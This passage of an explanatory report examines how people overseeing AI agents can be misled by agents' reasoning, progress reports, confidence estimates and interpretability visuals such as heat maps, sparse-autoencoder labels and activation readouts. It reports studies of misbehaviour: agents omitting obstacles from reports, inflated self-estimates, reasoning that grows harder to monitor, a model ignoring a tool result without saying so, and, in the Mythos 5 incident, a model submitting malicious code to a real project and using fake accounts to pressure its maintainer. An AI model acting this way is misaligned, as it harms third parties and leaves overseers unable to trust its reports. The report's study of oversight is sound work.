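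Both models date from early 2025, but the problem persists in newer ones. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Yet eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor. A developer can improve a model's behaviour while its reasoning becomes less revealing. If the system that raised the flags relied partly on the models' reasoning, some of the drop could have occurred because Astra's reasoning revealed less.

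### Progress reports

Operators who skip an agent's reasoning usually still read its closing report. The report can mislead even if every sentence is true, because it may leave out an obstacle that stopped part of the work.

If the database agent couldn't open one branch's customer file, it might still truthfully report that it had merged 1,000 duplicates. The employee would assume the job was complete. Operators can't distinguish a report that leaves out an obstacle from one about a job without obstacles, unless they already know what the report should have covered.

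Reports may also include an estimate of how likely the work is to be correct. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested such estimates on 100 difficult programming tasks. Agents built on three models wrote patches, or changes to a program's code. A second agent on the same model then estimated the probability that the patch worked. The reviewing agents could read the code but couldn't run tests. The table also gives the AUC, where 0.5 means that the estimates were no better than chance at separating good patches from bad ones:

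| Model | Patches that worked | Average estimate after seeing the patch | AUC before any work | AUC after seeing the patch | AUC when told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

An operator who believed the Gemini estimates would have expected 77 working patches out of 100 and received 22. The estimates were also nearly useless for choosing which patches to inspect. Reviewers that saw a finished patch did slightly worse at this than those that saw only the task, perhaps because a tidy patch looks convincing. With only 100 tasks, the differences in AUC could be due to chance. On one task where the patch failed, the estimate rose from 45% before the work to 82% after it.

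Telling the reviewers to look for bugs made their estimates less inflated. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad patches, so an operator would have been less overconfident but no better able to tell which patches to check. With the other two models, estimates fell more for bad patches than for good ones, but this difference could be due to chance.

Doubts that arose during the work were no more informative. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at the three-quarter point, and it fell slightly further on tasks that succeeded than on those that failed. An operator who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have stopped tasks that were going to succeed as well as ones that were going to fail.

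In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 39% of practitioners said they used another tool or agent to check an agent's work. A second opinion helps less if both agents make the same mistakes. For 87% of the tasks in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, all three models made the same prediction, before any work began, about whether a patch would succeed. Only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

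These results don't show how accurately an agent would judge its own work if it could run the tests. Newer models would also solve more of the tasks, which would narrow the gap between estimates and results without making the estimates more useful for finding failures.

### Answers about the agent's own conduct

Operators can also ask an agent what it would do or whether an action is acceptable, but the answer may be a poor guide to its behaviour. In July 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. No harm resulted.

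The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, its actions went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations.

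In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. They observed what the model did and, separately, asked it about the limits of the task. The model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results with models from other developers.

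A model can say that a hacking attack is wrong and still carry it out during a long task. The question and the task are very different inputs, and training can make the model respond well to the first without changing what it does in the second. Calling this hypocrisy, as we might if a person did it, assumes that one settled intention lies behind both the answer and the attack. The answer shows that the model can recognise the harm, but not that this recognition will guide its actions.

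The employee could make the same mistake with the database agent. If they asked whether it should merge a father's record with his son's, it would almost certainly say no. They might then stop checking for such merges, even though the agent could still make them whenever the records looked alike.

The model's reasoning during the attacks was also misleading. It often described the people targeted as part of the simulation, with invalid justifications. But the model also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that real people would be harmed, so a belief that nobody was real can't easily explain those attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as unreal.

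The attack rates come from a hacking test with the safeguards off, so they are weak evidence of how often an office agent would misbehave. The gap between agents' answers and their actions is more likely to matter in other settings, because an operator who questions an agent before giving it a job relies on its answers matching what it will do.

### Why displayed reasoning is still useful evidence

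Displayed reasoning is still useful to operators. Chen and colleagues regard it as a promising way to notice bad behaviour, though not to rule it out. Suppose the database agent makes 40 of its 1,000 merges only because the records were adjacent in the file, and gives that reason in its displayed reasoning for ten of them. The employee who reads it would find ten merges with an absurd reason, which is strong evidence of a problem. But 30 of the other 990 merges have the same fault, a rate of about 3%, compared with 4% across all the merges. A merge is therefore only slightly more likely to be sound if its reasoning doesn't mention the fault.

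Displayed reasoning may also reveal more when a task is harder to do without it. The models in Chen and colleagues' tests could follow a hint without mentioning it. But a model that can't complete a long calculation in one step has to write down intermediate results and use them later. An operator can check those results, and an error in one of them may explain an error in the answer.

Reasoning can point to a fault even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its conclusion. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' examples, a patch was supposed to make a library website return an extra identifier for each book. An agent told to look for bugs wrote that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out. A programmer could confirm this by reading the code, without trusting the agent. The patch failed, although the ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of working.

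Even the invalid justifications Mythos 5 gave were useful to investigators. They suggested a possible cause of the model's behaviour, a belief that nobody was real. Järviniemi and colleagues could compare this explanation with the model's answers to direct questions, which suggested that the explanation was at best incomplete.

The employee can use the database agent's reasoning in the same way. If the agent wrote in one entry that two records were adjacent, the employee can have ordinary software list every merge of adjacent records and then compare the original records. That list would include the 30 merges for which the agent never mentioned the records' position.

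## How interpretability visuals can mislead experts

Someone with access to a model's internal numbers can study them instead of relying on what an agent writes about itself. For example, the vendor of the database agent might have a data scientist find out why the agent merged a father's record with his son's. Software can turn the model's numbers into an interpretability visual, a picture of how the model works. Such a picture can mislead even though it looks like stronger evidence than the agent's own account. It may misrepresent the model, or the data scientist may misread an accurate picture. A better method would solve the first problem and better training might solve the second, so it matters which one a study tested.

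Five kinds of visual are common. In the table, a unit is one small calculation inside a neural network, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input.

| Visual | What it shows | How researchers make it |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | The parts of an input that influenced the output | Calculate how much a small change to each pixel or word would change the output, and colour the input accordingly |
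| Feature-importance chart | How much each fact, such as age, counted | Divide the prediction among the facts and draw the shares as bars or curves |
| Feature visualization | An image that strongly excites one unit | Start from random noise and keep adjusting the pixels to raise the unit's activation |
| Labelled feature | When one internal pattern is active | Collect the inputs on which the pattern is strongest and describe what they share |
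| Attribution graph | The internal steps from a prompt to an output | Replace parts of the model with simpler ones and calculate how much each contributes to the next |

Data scientists call an input such as age a "feature", while interpretability researchers use the word for a pattern of activity inside the model. From here on, "feature" means the internal pattern, except in "feature-importance chart".

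### Data scientists and feature-importance charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 people who worked with machine learning at a large technology company. Each received data from the 1994 US census, a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, and one of two charting tools, InterpretML or SHAP. InterpretML builds a model that adds up a separate curve for each fact about a person, so its charts show the model itself. SHAP explains a more complex model using Shapley values, which also produced the coloured loan table in the experiment by Chromik and colleagues.

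The researchers built six common problems into the task and asked questions that should have exposed them:

| Problem | What the researchers did | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Replaced the age of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average | 4 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work now | 10 |
| Duplicate categories | Listed federal employees under three different names | 1 |
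| Repeated facts | Included education twice, in words and as a number | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Sorted working hours into bands such as 30–60 a week | 3 |
| Too few cases | Asked for improvements based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 |

Participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though any mention of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

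The charts accurately showed what the model had learned from the false ages. So many high earners were now listed as 38 that the model predicted a high income for anyone of exactly that age, which appeared on the charts as a spike. One participant said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This participant took the chart as evidence that the pattern was real, when it should have led them to check the data.

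Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with rearranged labels, so that the least important facts appeared most important and vice versa. They had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they rated the explanations just as reasonable and the model just as ready for use. About two-thirds of all respondents leaned towards deploying the model. No more than 5.6% could accurately describe what the score on any of the charts meant, and about half got it wrong, often by mistaking it for the model's prediction.

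People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. People who felt they understood the charts also tended to read them better. But neither result held for everyone. One participant with four years' experience saw no warning signs in the rearranged charts, while the spike in ages worried another with two months' experience.

The survey participants couldn't explore the data themselves, as they would at work, and everyone in the study had a single session with tools from 2020. The study therefore can't show how well people would do with current tools after practice. However, Kaur et al. (2024) cite several studies, some earlier and some later, in which both practitioners and lay users misused or over-trusted such tools.

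### Heat maps that survive a scrambled network

The simplest heat maps use the gradient, which measures how much the network's score for an answer would change if one pixel changed slightly. Some methods then multiply the gradient by the pixel's brightness:

Influence of a pixel = gradient × brightness

In an image of a white digit on a black background, black pixels have a brightness of 0 and white pixels a brightness of 1. The map multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. If the gradient is 2 at a background pixel and 3 at a digit pixel, the map shows 0 and 3, so the digit stands out. Replacing the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with random ones might change the gradients to −4 and −1. The map would then show 0 and −1, and the digit would still stand out, although the network can no longer recognize digits.

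Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this test on real image networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomized the weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the heat maps before and after. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should, and so did maps from GradCAM, which draws a coarser map from one of the network's last layers. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while working back through the network, barely changed even when every weight was random.

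Methods that multiply each pixel's score by its brightness gave a mixed result. In a map of a small bird, the outline remained visible after the researchers randomized several parts of the network. The randomization had scrambled which pixels counted for or against the answer, but a person looking at the outline could easily miss that.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Some of the resulting maps still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. The researchers point out that an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines, produces images similar to these maps without a trained network.

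These tests evaluated the method without asking people to interpret the maps, and their result depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated them on pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and produced visibly different maps for a random network. When a picture contains only a bird, a map of what the network used may look much like the bird's outline, whatever the method. Failing the original test is a reason not to trust a method's maps on sight, but it doesn't prove that the method never works.

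In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked nearly 1,000 online participants to judge image classifiers by their explanations. Some explanations were heat maps, while others matched parts of the picture to typical examples from training. The main tests used bird species, which most people can't tell apart, and left out the species' names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they had to choose the correct prediction from four, each with an explanation, they were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

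Participants nevertheless preferred a model with explanations, and would switch to one without them only if it was about 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asked people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and hid some of the numbers the classifiers used. This may have made the explanations less useful than they would be in practice. The participants were also lay people, so the figures don't show how often a specialist would accept a wrong prediction.

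### Images that excite a unit

Photographs are a poor guide to what a unit responds to, because features such as a dog's eyes and face nearly always appear together. A feature visualization, which is a computer-generated image, is supposed to separate them. If the unit responds only to eyes, the image might show rows of eyes and no dog.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether feature visualizations help people predict what a unit will do. They had 323 online workers study nine images that strongly activated a unit in InceptionV1, an image network. The workers then saw two copies of a new photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more.

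People who saw no example images were right 60% of the time, apparently by guessing which part of the photograph mattered. Those who saw feature visualizations were right about 67% of the time, as were those who saw ordinary photographs that activated the unit. Always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered would have scored about 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the online workers, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the workers' scores.

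Some units had an obvious pattern, such as yellow and black, and people predicted them well. For many others, people's performance was close to guessing. The images in a published article may therefore mislead readers if they were chosen for their clarity.

### One neuron with several meanings

To interpret a neuron in a language model, researchers often find the real sentences that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the pattern they see can depend on which dataset the sentences come from.

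Anyone who looked at only one dataset would have formed a convincing but wrong idea of what neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT did. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the ones that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, which suggested that it detected questions about songs. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences described events and began with dates, such as "On 15 September 1940". In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and cases.

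This is an interpretability illusion, a clear pattern in the evidence that doesn't reflect what the network has learned in general. Ranking buildings by height could create a similar illusion. The ten tallest buildings might all be churches in one town and grain silos in another, but height doesn't mean "church" in one and "silo" in the other. Each collection of text covers only part of what people write, and BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The top ten sentences from one collection therefore tend to resemble one another, even if the neuron doesn't respond to what they share.

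To test how easily people find such patterns, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look at sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets chosen using single neurons, 27 of 33 chosen using random combinations of neurons, and four of 29 made up of random sentences. A pattern is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a special role, since arbitrary combinations of neurons produce patterns about as often. The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four collections.

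The obvious remedy is to use more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may avoid the illusion because its examples came from several sources and its neurons each helped predict one particular word. It adds that the illusion could still arise if a neuron's strongest responses all came from one kind of text.

### Automatic labels

Single neurons have another weakness, which is that they often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers now address this with tools such as the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. According to *DECODE* (2026), these dictionaries typically contain between 16,384 and 262,144 features, too many for people to inspect, so language models write the labels.

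*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of feature descriptions. A language model reads up to ten of the texts that activate a feature most, along with some that activate it less, and writes a one-sentence description of the feature. A second model sees only the description and a new text, and predicts whether the feature will be active. AUC measures how well these predictions separate active cases from inactive ones. The harder version of the test includes texts on which the feature is inactive but a similar one is active.

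This is better than reading ten sentences and trusting one's impression, because a wrong label can fail the test. But a label may pass and still mislead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that a label that performs well may fail when the data change, the problem Bolukbasi and colleagues found. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) adds that one description can fit several unrelated features.

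A feature can also have arbitrary exceptions. *DECODE* describes "feature absorption", in which a feature seems to track a concept but doesn't activate in some cases because another feature activates instead. A feature labelled "surnames", for instance, might respond to Jones and Patel but not to Smith. If the vendor's data scientist used it to find every record in which the agent had noticed a surname, they would miss all the Smiths and have no reason to suspect that any were missing.

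The location where a feature activates in an image can also mislead. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) examined an image model that mixes information from the whole picture before a feature becomes active. One feature that seemed to detect roaring faces required the eyes and nose as well as an open mouth. All of this evidence concerns the method, so it would apply even to a reader who understood the labels perfectly.

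### Is naming a part mistaken for understanding it?

Suppose the data scientist finds a feature labelled "relatives", which is active whenever two records belong to members of one family. The label describes only when the feature is active, but the data scientist could easily conclude from it that the agent takes family relationships into account when it decides on a merge. The agent might register that two people are related and merge their records anyway.

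*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* distinguishes three claims that need different tests. A feature may predict something, researchers may be able to steer the model with it, or the model may use it in its own decisions. If the data scientist strengthens the "relatives" feature and the agent stops merging family members, they have found a way to steer the agent. To learn whether the agent normally uses the feature, they would have to switch it off for pairs the agent leaves separate and see whether the agent now merges them. Even if nothing changed, another feature might be doing the same job.

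A description can reliably indicate when a feature is active without clearly explaining what the feature does. *From Input to Output* (2026) scored descriptions of features at different depths of a language model. Descriptions in the first layer were the most reliable guide to when a feature was active, with scores of 0.96. But the link between a feature and its effect on the output was modestly clearer at layer 24, which scored 4.28 compared with 3.94 in the first layer.

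The method allows this mistake, and a survey by Kaur and colleagues offers some evidence that experts make it. When asked what the score on a chart meant, between 23% and 48% of the data scientists, depending on the chart, simply repeated the axis title. They may have mistaken a name for an explanation, as people do in the illusion of explanatory depth. But the survey took about 44 minutes, and some participants may have copied the title to save time.

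The 2026 survey explicitly treats every label as a hypothesis, so specialists may be more careful. Researchers could test this directly by showing specialists labelled features, asking them to predict what switching each one off would do, and comparing their predictions with the results. Without such evidence, it is reasonable to say that labels make the confusion easy, but not that most experts are confused.

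### Graphs of internal steps

Attribution graphs are meant to show the roles that features play as well as their names. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) explains how researchers build them. They first make a replacement model, in which features that people can label stand in for some of the original model's dense calculations. They then run one prompt through it and draw a graph with the words of the prompt at one end, the candidates for the next word at the other, and the active features in between. Each arrow's weight estimates how much one feature contributed to the next.

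A graph like this describes the replacement model, although it can look like a circuit diagram of the original. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces the steps of an image generator, warns that a graph can be perfectly consistent with the replacement and still wrongly predict what happens in the original. Experiments on the replacement can't reveal such an error, because the graph was derived from it. *DifFRACT* therefore switches off features in the original generator and compares the changes with the graph's predictions. Even an accurate graph explains the model's behavior on only a single prompt.

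Researchers must judge what each feature in the graph does. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *ADAG* that earlier work relied on ad hoc interpretation, with people inspecting examples by hand. Their system groups features by what activates them and what they affect, then uses a language model to describe each group. They used it to find groups in Llama 3.1 8B that were responsible for a harmful answer and could be used to steer the model. This approach makes the descriptions more systematic and less dependent on one person's impression, but it doesn't test how well people understand the finished graph.

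### Readouts in words

A newer method describes a model's activations in a paragraph of text instead of a picture. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models to describe the activations of Anthropic's Claude models. One model in each pair writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the reward.

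These readouts can mislead because they are so easy to read. Anthropic's researchers found that the readouts contained false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. The general theme was usually right, but specific details could be wrong. For a text about historical records from a Korean dynasty, for example, a readout might name a book that the text never mentioned. The researchers recommend looking for themes and for claims that recur over several words, and checking important claims by other means.

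They followed this advice when Claude Opus 4.6 ignored the result from a calculation tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Readouts suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance. An attribution graph supported this, with a feature for "ends in 91" outweighing one for "ends in 92". Two methods that read the same activations might share an error, but their agreement is better evidence than either alone.

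*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that accurately rebuilding a model's activations from a text description does not guarantee that the description will inform a human reader correctly. Suppose the describing model wrote "father" for every son and "son" for every father, and the model that rebuilds the activations learned to swap them back. The rebuilt activations would be just as accurate, but a person reading the description would mistake every father for a son and every son for a father.

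Denamganaï then tested readouts for two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Each test paired a true account of a conversation with fluent false versions that changed one or two claims. A language model acted as judge and was scored on a scale where 0% matched a judge given the wrong evidence and 100% was a perfect ranking. The judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when given the readout, and at least 92% when given the conversation itself. In other tests, readouts were much better for identifying which conversation an account described. A reader would therefore get the topic right but could still believe a false account of the conversation.

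An overseer can settle those cases by reading the conversation, without a readout. A readout would be more useful for learning something the text doesn't show, such as whether a hint caused the model's answer. Denamganaï tested this too, and found that a simple statistical test could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the hint never appeared in the readouts.

An earlier paper, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), raised a related doubt about older methods of putting activations into words. On tasks such as naming a country's currency, Llama 3.1 8B was right 64% of the time both when it described activations with the better of two methods and when it was given only the original text. The descriptions often reflected the describing model's own knowledge rather than what the other model had represented.

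But readouts can reveal information that isn't in the prompt. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used 12 models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The word appeared in readouts at 14% to 27% of the positions tested, although the prompts never contained it. Methods are also improving. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a form of training that curbs the growth of false claims.

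All these results concern the method, and language models did most of the reading. People may check readouts more carefully than the models did, or a fluent paragraph may convince them more easily.

### Blind prediction and intervention

Defenders of interpretability can reply that researchers can test visuals instead of giving up on them. One test is to hide the visual and have people predict what the model will do with new inputs. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) did this with 1,150 online participants in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. In each of three lessons, people studied five pictures with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without seeing any heat maps.

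The researchers used three networks. One told huskies from wolves partly by the background, such as snow or grass. Another distinguished two families of leaves, and the third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the animals, half the network's answers were wrong, so participants couldn't succeed just by naming the animal. The table shows how often participants correctly predicted the network's answer after the third lesson. SmoothGrad averages heat maps over slightly altered copies of a picture.

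| What people saw while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heat map | 63% | 79% | 59% |
| A map of whatever stands out, made without the network | 61% | 80% | 49% |
| GradCAM | 84% | 82% | 54% |
| SmoothGrad | 78% | 86% | 61% |

In the husky test, GradCAM maps clearly helped. They drew attention to the background, and people could use what they had learned on new pictures. In the fox test, none of the six methods tested reliably helped. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows where to look but not what matters there. If it highlights the ears of both foxes, people still don't know whether the network is responding to the ears' shape, size or colour.

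They also tested how faithful each method's maps were to the network by removing the highlighted pixels and measuring how much the network's answer changed. Methods that scored better on this test were not more useful to people.

The other way to test a visual is to change the part of the model it describes and see whether the output changes as expected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a couplet. After a first line about grabbing a carrot, Opus 4.6 would normally end the second line with "rabbit", and the readout suggested that it had already planned to. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the readout. They then turned the original and edited readouts back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. With a strong enough change, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

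The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense. It might also have promoted the word "mouse" without affecting any plan, so the researchers ran another test. The user asked for an odd number, but a hidden instruction rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the readout and altered the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. This is better evidence than the first test that the readout had captured something the model used, because no odd number appeared in the edit.

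An intervention can mislead if it puts the model in a state it would never normally reach. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore treats a heat map or similar visual as faithful only if its scores predict the effects of interventions and training has prepared the model for the states those interventions produce. A grey square over part of a photograph may fail the second condition, because the network may react to the square as well as to what it hides.

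Intervention tests whether a visual represents the model accurately, but finding out whether people learn from the visual requires testing their predictions. The vendor could have some of its staff study 15 of the agent's merges with heat maps and others study the same merges without them. Both groups would then predict how the agent will handle 20 new pairs of records, including fathers and sons who share a name. If the groups did equally well, the heat maps would have added nothing to the staff's mental models of the agent, even if the maps were accurate.

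## Whether teaching how a system works improves oversight

The vendor of the database agent could teach the staff how the agent works instead of supplying more logs and pictures. A short course might explain what a language model is, which parts of a customer record the agent reads and how it issues a merge command. It seems obvious that employees who took the course would supervise the agent better. This assumes that a structural model, which covers how a system works inside, makes someone a better overseer than a functional model alone.

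Research on driving gives some evidence that teaching people how a system works improves oversight. *From Use to Oversight* cites a 2020 study in which drivers who understood the logic of adaptive cruise control were better at overriding it when it behaved unsafely than drivers who only knew how to operate it. But unlike a language model, cruise control follows rules that an instructor can explain in full.

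### Learning to operate a control panel

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, taught 40 people to make a light flash on a panel of switches, buttons and indicators. Half learned ten procedures by rote, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. The other half first learned that the panel fired a phaser, a weapon on the starship in *Star Trek*. A diagram showed power flowing from the ship through a booster into two storage units, then to the phaser from whichever unit the operator selected. After passing a quiz on the diagram, this group received the same training in the procedures as the first.

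| | Learned by rote | Learned how it worked first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 270 seconds | 194 seconds |
| Correct over three tests | 67% | 80% |
| Correct after a week | 71% | 78% |
| Took a shortcut where one existed, after a week | 16% | 48% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 20.1 seconds | 16.8 seconds |

The shortcuts are the most relevant result for oversight. Some procedures deliberately included steps that the indicator lights had already shown would fail. People who knew the diagram could work this out and skip those steps.

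Learning the diagram took 19 minutes on average and saved less than 13 minutes of training, so it would save time overall only if people kept using the panel. It also didn't prevent some serious errors. In one malfunction the phaser itself was broken. The main storage unit's light was on, which showed that power was reaching it, so switching to the other unit couldn't help. Yet about 80% of the people who had learned the diagram tried the other unit, as did 90% of the rest. The experimenters had taken the diagram away before the tests, and people in both groups had apparently settled on a simple rule of trying the other unit when one failed.

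The diagram may even have encouraged one kind of mistake. People who had learned it were more likely to declare the device broken without pressing the firing button, when pressing it would have worked. This mistake made up 28% of their errors, compared with 5% in the rote group.

In a second experiment, ten students had to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. The five who knew the diagram needed 7.4 actions on average to find their first procedure, which takes at least seven. Four of the other five started with a procedure that takes five actions, but needed 26 to find it. Students without the diagram developed theories, such as that the device never worked twice in a row, and some suspected the experimenters of tricking them. But by their third round of malfunctions, they needed about as few actions as the taught group had in its second. The database employee can't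 safely learn by trial and error on live customer records.

### Wiring diagrams and physics lessons

Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, separated the kinds of information in the *Star Trek* lesson. Thirty students had to work out how to operate the panel in ten situations. Some first learned which switch and light belonged to each component, with or without the science fiction. Others learned only the imaginary physics of the phaser, in which matter meets antimatter and "energon rings" store the energy. That lesson was about as long as the others and also ended in a quiz, but it didn't mention the controls.

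| What students learned first | Average actions per situation |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how the device worked | 24.3 |
| The physics only | 17.7 |
| The connections only | 6.3 |
| The connections and the story | 6.3 |

Knowing the connections made a large difference. The gap between 17.7 and 24.3 could be due to chance, but with only five students in each of those groups, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the physics.

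This fits Kieras and Bovair's earlier explanation that knowing how a device works helps only if people can work out from it what to do. Such knowledge can help even if it is shallow and incomplete. It is useless when the procedure is obvious, which is why nobody needs to understand a telephone exchange to make a call. It can do harm if people learn it wrongly.

An overseer has to decide what to check and when to step in, so the useful facts are the ones that help with those decisions. A lecture on how developers train language models is like the physics lesson, while a list of the fields that the database agent reads is like the wiring diagram. If the list doesn't include birth dates, the employee can infer that the agent has trouble telling apart a father and son who share a name and address.

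The comparison with AI is loose, because the panel had only a few parts and followed fixed rules. The lesson also covered everything that could go wrong with the panel, which no course could do for a language model.

### Teaching people about a music recommender

The internet radio station that Kulesza and colleagues built is closer to a modern AI system, since it used machine learning and adapted to each listener. All participants had a 15-minute tutorial on using the station, and half had another 15 minutes on how it worked. Both groups then used it at home for five days.

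The researchers tested understanding with six multiple-choice questions about which action would best achieve something a listener might want. The taught group did better on the first day and on the last, so the extra 15 minutes had a lasting effect. Neither group's score changed significantly in between, so five days of use hadn't taught the other group what the tutorial left out.

People who didn't get the extra lesson still became more confident. On the first day, they rated their confidence in their own account of the system at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.6 in the taught group. By the fifth day the ratings were 5.25 and 5.3, although the group without the lesson still understood the system less well. In this study, using the system without the extra lesson inflated people's confidence.

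The evidence is less clear that the teaching improved what people got from the station. Neither the extra lesson nor a higher score at the end predicted how satisfied they were with their playlists. People whose scores rose most during the five days were more likely to feel that adjusting the station had been worth the effort, but the rise in scores explained only about 7% of the variation in that feeling. These people may have managed the station better because they came to understand it, or they may have paid more attention because it was already going well.

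The extra lesson may also have made people more confident with computers in general. Of the 30 people who had it, 22 ended the study more confident that they could handle unfamiliar software, compared with 16 of the other 32. This confidence might make an overseer more willing to correct a system, or more willing to trust their own judgement that it needs no correcting. We can't tell which from this study, because a playlist can contain songs a listener dislikes but not errors they could miss.

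*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), a smaller follow-up, varied the explanations themselves. Seventeen people each listened to up to eight recommended songs and read printed sheets explaining how a recommender had chosen them. The sheets differed in soundness, meaning how truthful each part was, and in completeness, meaning how much of the system they covered. The researchers scored people's understanding from 0 to 10 by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones.

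Three of the four highest scores came from people whose sheets were both the most truthful and the most complete. Truthful detail about only part of the system worked badly, apparently because people concentrated on one complicated sheet and neglected the rest. People trusted the most simplified sheets least. These sheets explained each choice by a single feature of the song, and one participant couldn't understand why the explanation kept coming back to loudness. With four or five people per version, these patterns are only suggestive, but any short course on language models will have to simplify heavily, and people could distrust it too.

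All 17 people at some point thought the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though everyone had a sheet listing what it did use. One person had read the sheet several times and still asked whether the computer took the lyrics into account.

Listeners hear the lyrics, so they can easily forget that the software doesn't. An overseer could easily make the same mistake. If the employee's screen shows two birth dates, the employee will tend to assume that the agent has seen both, even if they were taught otherwise in the course.

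### The cover letters

*From Use to Oversight* tests the claim by giving people a language model with errors to catch. The researchers invited 48 people who knew little about AI writing tools to a laboratory in Montreal. Each watched a video about a writing assistant, then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. Pressing Tab brought up five suggestions for continuing the text. The researchers made sure that two of the five contained a spelling or grammar mistake.

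For half of the participants, the video explained only how to use the assistant. For the other half, it also explained that a language model generated a list of suggestions, that software filtered and trimmed the list, and that the text already in the letter affected the next suggestions. The second group did better on questions about how the assistant worked. The researchers expected this group to accept fewer flawed suggestions and write more correct letters.

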